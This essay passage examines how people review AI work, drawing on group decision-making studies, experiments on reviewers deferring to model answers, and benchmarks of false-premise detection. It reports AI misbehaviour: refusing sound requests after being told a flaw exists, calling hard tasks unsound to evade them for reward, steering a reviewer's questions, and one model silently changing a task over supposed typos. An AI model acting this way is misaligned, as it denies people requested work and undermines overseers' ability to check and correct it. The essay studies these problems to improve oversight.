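In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan and the assumptions behind it without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second team writes a counterplan based on the opposite assumptions. The two sides debate, and the group then writes a new plan.

Suppose the clinic's staff plan to send a reminder that names the doctor, and they write down their assumption that patients forget their appointments. A devil's advocate could ask how they know. Under dialectical inquiry, a second team would have to assume that patients remember their appointments and miss them anyway, and recommend what the clinic should do. That would probably lead to the buses fairly quickly. But the procedure can reverse only the assumptions that somebody has identified, so if the staff had written down only that patients read their texts in the morning,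 the opposite assumption would lead to an evening text.

*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes the 1969 field study in which Mason introduced dialectical inquiry. A company's top executives had split into two camps with nearly opposite views of how to run it. Mason took ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every figure could support either camp's plan. The executives had thought they disagreed about the data, but they disagreed about assumptions. Mason had no comparison group, so the study can't show that the plan they wrote afterwards was better than the one they would have written without the procedure.

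Mitroff, who worked with Mason, saw dialectical inquiry as a way to discover new options rather than to choose the best of a fixed set. Unlike in most AI debate experiments, neither side has to win, and the final plan may be one that neither proposed. A debate between two reminder texts would resemble dialectical inquiry only if one side had to deny an assumption that both texts share.

Devil's advocacy is closer to critique but usually broader. The devil's advocate is supposed to attack the plan's assumptions, while AI critics have mostly learned to find faults in answers.

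Both procedures start from a proposed plan, the weakness Baer and colleagues warned about. Simko makes a similar complaint about dialectical inquiry.

### Results with students and managers

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both procedures with consensus in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making* (1986). According to Simko, groups of MBA students analysed a business case and recommended what to do. Management teachers and researchers then scored the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The study is unusually relevant here because it scored assumptions, while experiments on AI oversight mostly measure only whether the reviewer reached the right verdict.

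Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their group's decision. Overseers who choose a review procedure by asking reviewers which they prefer might therefore choose the one that does least to improve assumptions.

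Some of the discomfort may wear off. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison with middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989). Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again outperformed consensus, this time with no difference between the two. Members of groups using either procedure reported reconsidering their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did, but they still accepted the final decisions less readily. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and reacted more favourably to the process.

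Later experiments favoured devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared groups meeting in person with groups communicating by computer. Groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or received an expert's plan. Considering more solutions should help when a question leaves out a good option, although these groups were all solving the problem they were given.

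Simko reports that Schwenk's 1989 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found neither procedure superior to the other. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. There is therefore reasonable support for having somebody challenge a plan, but the results don't clearly favor either procedure.

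Which method works better may depend on whether people take part in the argument or only read it. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that this affected the results. Case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy.

In one of the reading experiments, which Simko describes, Cosier and colleagues (1978) had 108 undergraduates manage a small simulated shop. Some read a plan and a critique of it, others read a plan and a counterplan, and nobody held a debate. Students with the critique earned higher profits in all three simulated markets. A person who reads an AI critic's comments is in much the same position as these students, so this is mild evidence for critiques over opposing proposals. The result also fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that removing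 rebuttals from AI debates made no measurable difference.

### What a business case leaves out

A business case comes with its information already collected. Simko notes that Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledged this limit in their own work, since managers usually have to learn what information they need and where to find it. Learning this is most of the difficulty for the clinic. A case with the bus timetable in its appendix would test whether people connect the timetable with the missed appointments, but not whether they would think to look for a timetable.

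*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports that groups using either procedure did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. The procedures therefore seem to work partly by getting more out of what the members already know. A single reviewer of an AI system's work would miss that benefit, and several reviewers might get it only if they knew different things.

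Expert scores are another weak point, because the experts may share the assumptions they are scoring. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) avoided expert scores by having 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers run a company in a computer game. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, and they were more satisfied with the process than consensus groups were, contrary to the 1986 result. But Chanin and Simko treated higher investment as a sign of better long-term planning, and a company can also invest too much. Only two groups of managers used each procedure, which is too few to say much about managers in particular.

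Participants' impressions can be misleading. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) tested dialectical inquiry in groups whose members worked in different places and communicated by computer. Members felt they had evaluated the problem more deeply than consensus groups did, but their decisions were no more effective.

These exercises give some reason to include an explicit challenge to assumptions when reviewing AI work. They provide much less evidence about how well this would work for one reviewer facing a system that knows more than the reviewer does.

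### Objections that nobody believes

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued that objections are less useful when they come from a devil's advocate, who objects because the role requires it. An early experiment suggested that people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who people knew held the assigned position, one who they knew did not, and one whose beliefs they did not know. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, judged by the number and quality of the solutions people produced.

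Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) reports that people heard identical arguments whether the dissent was sincere or assigned, so the arguments were not the reason for their different effects. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that a lone challenge to a majority can free other people to think for themselves, even when the challenge is wrong.

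This is a problem for the proposal to hold a separate debate about whether a question is well framed, because one debater would have to attack the question whatever the evidence. A human judge who knows this may not take the attack very seriously, and the same could happen with a critic that must find a fault in everything it reads. An objection might be more persuasive if the system had been free to accept the question, or if it came from a second person who had looked at the task separately and disagreed. However, none of the dissenters in these experiments was an AI system, and people may respond differently to a machine. Devil's advocacy also generally did better than no challenge at all, so an assigned objection is still worth having when no sincere one is available.

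### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who reviewed an AI model's answers on subjects they knew little about. They started by reanalysing an encouraging result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. One explanation was that people had cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes.

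Longer conversations were not associated with more correct answers. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people who got the answer right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who got it wrong. Those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

Such a strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person alone would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Together they would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, without the person checking any arguments. If a later model also knows everything the person knows, it will score 79% by itself, so the person will add nothing.

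Longer conversations could also mean harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. But the pattern didn't appear for questions about long stories that participants had no time to finish, whose answers they would rarely have known beforehand. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues conclude that knowledge the models lacked probably contributed to the earlier success, and that this advantage shrinks as models improve.

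They then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could have known which was right.

In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a model before answering. Half of them also read the model's arguments for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, about the same as the model. The 2025 version also reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This resembles the benefit that dialectical inquiry is supposed to have, although both arguments still addressed the question as asked.

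The second experiment was closer to careful review. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They gave an initial probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

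The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so accepting all of them would have worked just as well. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

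Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Participants often treated finding no contradiction as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the answer was correct.

Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply to simple procedures and not to scalable oversight in general. The reviewers were not experts, and the models date from 2023. Reviewers would probably be even more tempted to accept answers from stronger models.

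### Knowledge from outside the question

Finding no contradiction is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and the search never finds a contradiction when the answer is right. If it finds one 80% of the time when the answer is wrong, then finding none raises the chance that the answer is right to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20) ≈ 94%. If it finds one only 20% of the time when the answer is wrong, the chance rises to just 79%.

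Searching for information about the answer is even less likely to expose a framing error. A reviewer at the clinic who checks whether naming the doctor makes reminders more effective will read about reminders, not buses. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong should remain about as unsure of the manager's question as before. But if reviewers behave like Recchia's participants, they may become more confident in the whole task.

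Recchia and colleagues studied answers and did not test badly framed questions, but their reanalysis suggests another problem. If the clinic's receptionist were the reviewer, they might know about the buses but not which text would work best. A receptionist who answered what they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest would approve its choice of text. Their most useful knowledge, about the buses, would never come up because nobody asked for it.

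This kind of knowledge may stay useful longer than the general knowledge that helped people in the earlier experiments. A better model will be more accurate about law and surgery, but it won't learn why this clinic's patients stay away unless somebody tells it or gives it access to the records. So people may still correct the framing of a task when they can no longer help much with the answers.

The timing of the request probably matters. Participants in the second experiment recorded a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still moved towards it. A probability doesn't record what a reviewer knows about the wider situation. It might work better to have the receptionist write down why patients miss appointments before reading any of the proposed texts, much as Baer and colleagues have teams list causes before they discuss solutions. Researchers could test this by giving some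 reviewers the texts first and asking others for causes first, then counting how many in each group mention the buses.

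## False alarms, evasion and the right to set the question

A false alarm is a challenge to the framing of a task that was soundly framed. If an experiment only counted how many reviewers mention the buses, someone who objects to every question would get the top score. Anything that makes challenges easier or more rewarding will probably produce more of them, and since most tasks are soundly framed, false alarms can easily outnumber correct challenges.

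### The cost of looking for bad premises

The usual way to catch a false presupposition is to have a model list what a question presupposes and then fact-check each item. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared this method with several others on four sets of questions, each containing both sound questions and ones with false presuppositions. In almost every setting, the methods that did better on the faulty questions did worse on the sound ones. Simply asking the model to answer worked best on sound questions and especially badly on faulty ones.

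To decide how much each of the two kinds of mistake should count, the researchers read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. When they weighted the scores by that share, simply answering did best overall. First asking the model whether the question contains a false presupposition did worst on all four sets.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking, where models tended to reject whatever they could not prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but also 67% of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, with web search, it rejected 94% of the false ones and 24% of the true ones. At that 24% rate, if mistakes are independent, a model checking a question with three true presuppositions has about a 56% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one (1 − 0.76³).

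The 13% may be too low for fields such as medicine and law, where people asking questions often lack background knowledge, and better evidence might make the fact-checking more accurate. Still, the result weakens the case for telling every critic to check the premises. Li and colleagues found that such an instruction helped, but they did not test it on problems with sound premises.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) did try it on sound problems in *PremiseSQL*. Models had to turn English questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. The researchers took 1,800 sound questions, made a flawed version of each, and gave all 3,600 to 16 models under three prompts. One prompt only asked for the SQL, another warned that the question might contain errors, and the third said the question was flawed, which was untrue for half of them.

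| Prompt | Flaws recognized | Sound questions called valid |
|---|---|---|
| Write the SQL | 32% | Not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67% | 83% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93% | 32% |

When the prompt asserted a flaw, the models usually agreed, whether or not there was one. Of the questions they called invalid under that prompt, 41% were sound. Qwen3.5-397B called only 0.5% of the sound questions valid, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most resistant model, called 70% of them valid. The milder warning gave a much better balance, though it worked mainly for obvious faults. With it, the models detected 97% of contradictions within a question but only 24% of ambiguities.

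A critic assigned to attack the question is in a similar position to a model that has been told a flaw exists. This is another reason, besides Nemeth's findings about devil's advocates, to let the critic conclude that the question is fine.

### How many challenges would be right

Half the questions in *PremiseSQL* were flawed, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. Suppose overseers review 1,000 tasks, 5% of which are badly framed, and their critics challenge 80% of the bad tasks and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 40 correct challenges and 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of the challenges are right.

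In general, let *b* be the share of tasks that are badly framed, *d* the share of those that critics challenge, and *f* the share of sound tasks that they challenge by mistake. The share of challenges that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Badly framed, *b* | Caught, *d* | Sound tasks challenged, *f* | Challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
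| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 13% | 80% | 10% | 54% |
| 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |

Catching every bad task barely helps, because it adds only 10 correct challenges and leaves all 95 false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more, since sound tasks outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. Critics would have to challenge no more than about 4% of sound tasks for at least half of their challenges to be right.

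The models in *PremiseSQL* were far from that. If only 5% of the questions had been flawed, about 17% of the "invalid" verdicts would have been right under the milder warning and about 7% under the prompt that asserted a flaw, compared with 5% for picking questions at random.

Adding critics can increase false alarms. If five critics review each task and any one of them can challenge it, they will catch nearly every bad task but also challenge 41% of the sound ones, and only 11% of their challenges will be right. If two critics review each task and both must agree to challenge it, they will catch only 64% of the bad tasks, but 77% of their challenges will be right. These figures assume that the critics' errors are independent, but critics with the same instructions may well make the same errors.

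Whether 30% is too low depends on what is at stake. If each badly framed task had a framing loss of 80 appointments, like the clinic's, 40 correct challenges could save 3,200 appointments. The challenges would then be worth having as long as each of the 95 false alarms lost fewer than about 34 appointments. With a framing loss of 2, that limit would be less than one appointment.

That comparison assumes people keep reading the challenges. A manager who finds that seven in ten are mistaken may reasonably start to skip them, and would then miss the three that are right. This may be the best argument for making challenges fairly hard to raise.

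### Calling a hard task unsound

False alarms can be evasive rather than honest mistakes, because a system that can't do a task may get more reward by saying that the task makes no sense. With the rewards used earlier, the chance of success needed to make a challenge worthwhile falls from 73% to 40% when a hard task lowers the expected reward for an ordinary answer from 0.6 to 0.1. Training could therefore produce the most challenges on hard tasks, where judges are least able to check them. Debaters who claim not to know the answer pose much the same problem.

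Some evasions are easy to expose. A single working query would disprove a model's claim that SQL cannot express a request, so another model can look for one. A claim that a research question is too vague to answer can't be disproved this way. The judge would have to decide whether a reasonable researcher could have proceeded, and a weak judge may defer to the model that made the claim.

Overseers could test for evasion by mixing in tasks they know are sound, some easy and some hard. A system that challenges the hard ones more often is either evading them or mistaking difficulty for a fault. The pairs in *PremiseSQL* serve a similar purpose, because a model that rejects both versions of a question has not shown that it found the flaw. The two-part answer is another safeguard, because it prevents a system from challenging a task instead of doing it.

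### Steering the reviewer's questions

A system can also influence which questions a reviewer asks. Suppose the clinic's AI system writes good reminders but has no information about transport. If the manager asks why patients miss appointments, it might give a long answer about forgetfulness in which every sentence is true. The manager would then probably ask about when to send the reminders.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, address this problem for a person questioning a language model about one claim. They note that the model's answers can steer what the person asks next. They also cite the experiments by Michael and colleagues, in which many judges who consulted a single adviser made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. They respond by letting the conversation take any course but restricting what counts as evidence.

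In their example, a model has written a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement, including that the speaker Lee's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule breaks one of the *J* requirements, a check done correctly finds the conflict with probability 1/*J*, whatever the model says. Other questions may help the organizer understand the schedule, but their answers don't count towards accepting it.

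The organizer keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q* after each passed check, where *q* is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass. The organizer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the organizer has asked.

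This can take many checks. With 100 requirements and an organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly, *q* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. To keep the risk at 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks. The organizer may also follow up suspicious entries, as long as each round still has a fixed chance of using a random check. If that chance is one half, the number of passed checks needed roughly doubles.

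This guarantee covers a fixed claim that is definitely true or false, and it depends on correct limits on how often a false claim passes and how often the person makes a mistake. If someone changes the claim, a new review begins. So the method protects the organizer from being steered away from a conflict in the schedule, but it doesn't address whether the conference needed that schedule. A model could still persuade the organizer to review a different claim that is easier to defend.

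Extending the guarantee to framing would be hard, because nobody can list every assumption behind a question the way the organizer lists requirements. Part of the method still applies, though. Before reading the system's reply, the clinic manager could choose a few things to check.

Steering doesn't require intent to mislead. Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without the random checks, in which one model questioned another. On very hard questions, one questioner accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of right ones, possibly because it challenged only the claims it partly understood.

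### Who may decide the framing

The obvious candidate to rule on a challenge is the principal, the person or organization the AI system works for. The principal knows the purpose of the task and is usually responsible for the result. On this view, a system that replaces the question makes a decision that belongs to the principal, even if its question is better. The parenting site's users had a similar concern about answers that dispute a parent's aims.

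OpenAI defended a version of this view in March 2026. It wants its models to follow a chain of command, made up of OpenAI's rules and the instructions of developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argued that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, it would in effect be deciding moral questions for everyone.

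But the principal may not be the person who bears the consequences. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* that the people a system affects should help to formulate its task. They think Black patients with experience of the American health system would probably have corrected the assumption behind the health algorithm that predicted cost.

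They propose that such people work with the developers to diagram the causes of a problem, and learn to build these models on their own. In a diagram of a lending system, for instance, arrows show that payments raise a group's average credit score, defaults lower it, and a higher score brings more loans. A more formal version tracks the number of borrowers over time. People who default leave the diagram through a small cloud, which marks the edge of the model, on the assumption that they have no further effect on the system.

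The cloud makes part of the framing visible, so someone who has defaulted on a loan could point to the cloud and explain what happens next. A patient at the clinic might draw an arrow from the bus timetable to the missed appointments.

Martin and colleagues report that public health and ecology projects have used the method, but they did not test it on a machine learning project. Their claim about the health algorithm is plausible but unproven. The method also takes too long for a single chatbot request, so it suits systems that will make many decisions about the same people. Affected people may also disagree with one another, and then somebody must still decide.

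So far, the clinic's manager and patients have wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that the manager asks for a text warning patients that the clinic will drop them after three missed appointments. This might serve the manager's purpose, because patients without a bus would leave the list and stop missing appointments. The standard used so far for a framing error is whether the question serves the asker's own purpose, and by that standard the manager's question may be sound. The patients object to the purpose itself, and an overseer who looks only at the manager's aims has no reason to consider their objection.

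The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz explained in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) why such objections can be hard to see. Scholars at the time often studied power by looking at who won open disagreements about decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from reaching a decision. In their example, a professor resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits through it in silence. The professor may fear seeming disloyal or expect to be alone in objecting, and the minutes of the meeting would show no dispute.

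The records of an oversight procedure could mislead in the same way. If reviewers can only use the form to pick the best text, a thousand reviews without a challenge are not evidence that anyone agreed with the question. Whoever writes the form has power over what reviewers can dispute, and may not realize it.

This argument supports letting reviewers challenge a question, but it is also a reason not to let AI systems set the question. A system that could reword tasks would have the same power over what people consider, and people would find its use of that power harder to notice than a wrong answer.

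### Raising a challenge and acting on it

Much of the conflict between these views disappears if a system can be allowed to raise a challenge without also being allowed to act on it. Telling the manager about the buses only raises the challenge and doesn't decide anything. The system acts on the challenge if it refuses to write the text or writes something else instead.

OpenAI and Anthropic both draw roughly this line in the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really'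 wants". The model should raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

According to Mowshowitz, the model should also check with users when they might not endorse a request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want, such as moving the clinic's hours. Under a new section, the model should flag disagreements with decisions, and the same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

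In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who says when a course of action seems mistaken but respects the principal's final decision. Claude may also decline to take part as a conscientious objector, but it must not resist through deception or sabotage. Mowshowitz sees rules of action in OpenAI's document and an emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. The two lead to nearly the same behavior in the clinic example, where the model should mention the buses and, if the manager still wants a reminder, write a good one.

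Neither document gives the patients a vote. Anthropic asks Claude to consider harm to people outside the conversation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models should attend to the circumstances of those affected. A model could tell the manager that dropping patients would hurt people who have no bus, but Martin and colleagues want more than a model speaking for the patients.

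These documents also describe aims more than results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If a rubric deducts points for adding a warning to a reminder, training on it would push a model away from the behavior both documents prescribe.

*PremiseSQL* shows how much the separation matters when a challenge is wrong. The table covers sound questions under the prompt that falsely asserted a flaw.

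| Model | Called the question valid | Wrote the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 70% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 36% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.5% | 0.4% |

LLaMA 4 Maverick and GPT-6.1-Sol accepted about the same share of sound questions, but LLaMA nearly always wrote the query anyway, while GPT-6.1-Sol usually did not. A LLaMA user would have a query and a mistaken objection to ignore, while a GPT-6.1-Sol user would often have only the objection. Lin and colleagues measured whether the models wrote SQL for these questions, not how useful it was, though in a separate check the rate of writing SQL closely tracked how often the queries ran successfully.

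In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the 95 false alarms would leave 95 people without the work they asked for if every challenge stopped the task. If the system did the work and attached each challenge as a note, those people would only spend a minute or two reading it. Overseers can therefore let systems raise challenges on fairly weak evidence, and require much stronger evidence before a system stops or changes the task. Stopping is still right when the work is impossible, as when two tests contradict each other, or when doing it would cause serious harm.

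Acting on a challenge without raising it, as Claude Mythos Preview did with supposed typos, is worse than either, because nobody gets the chance to disagree.

The manager may read the note about the buses and still ask for the reminder, perhaps for a good reason that the system doesn't know. The clinic could keep the note along with the manager's reason for setting it aside. Unlike the minutes of the professor's faculty meeting, this record would show the patients, or whoever runs the clinic next, that somebody raised the issue and who decided not to act on it.
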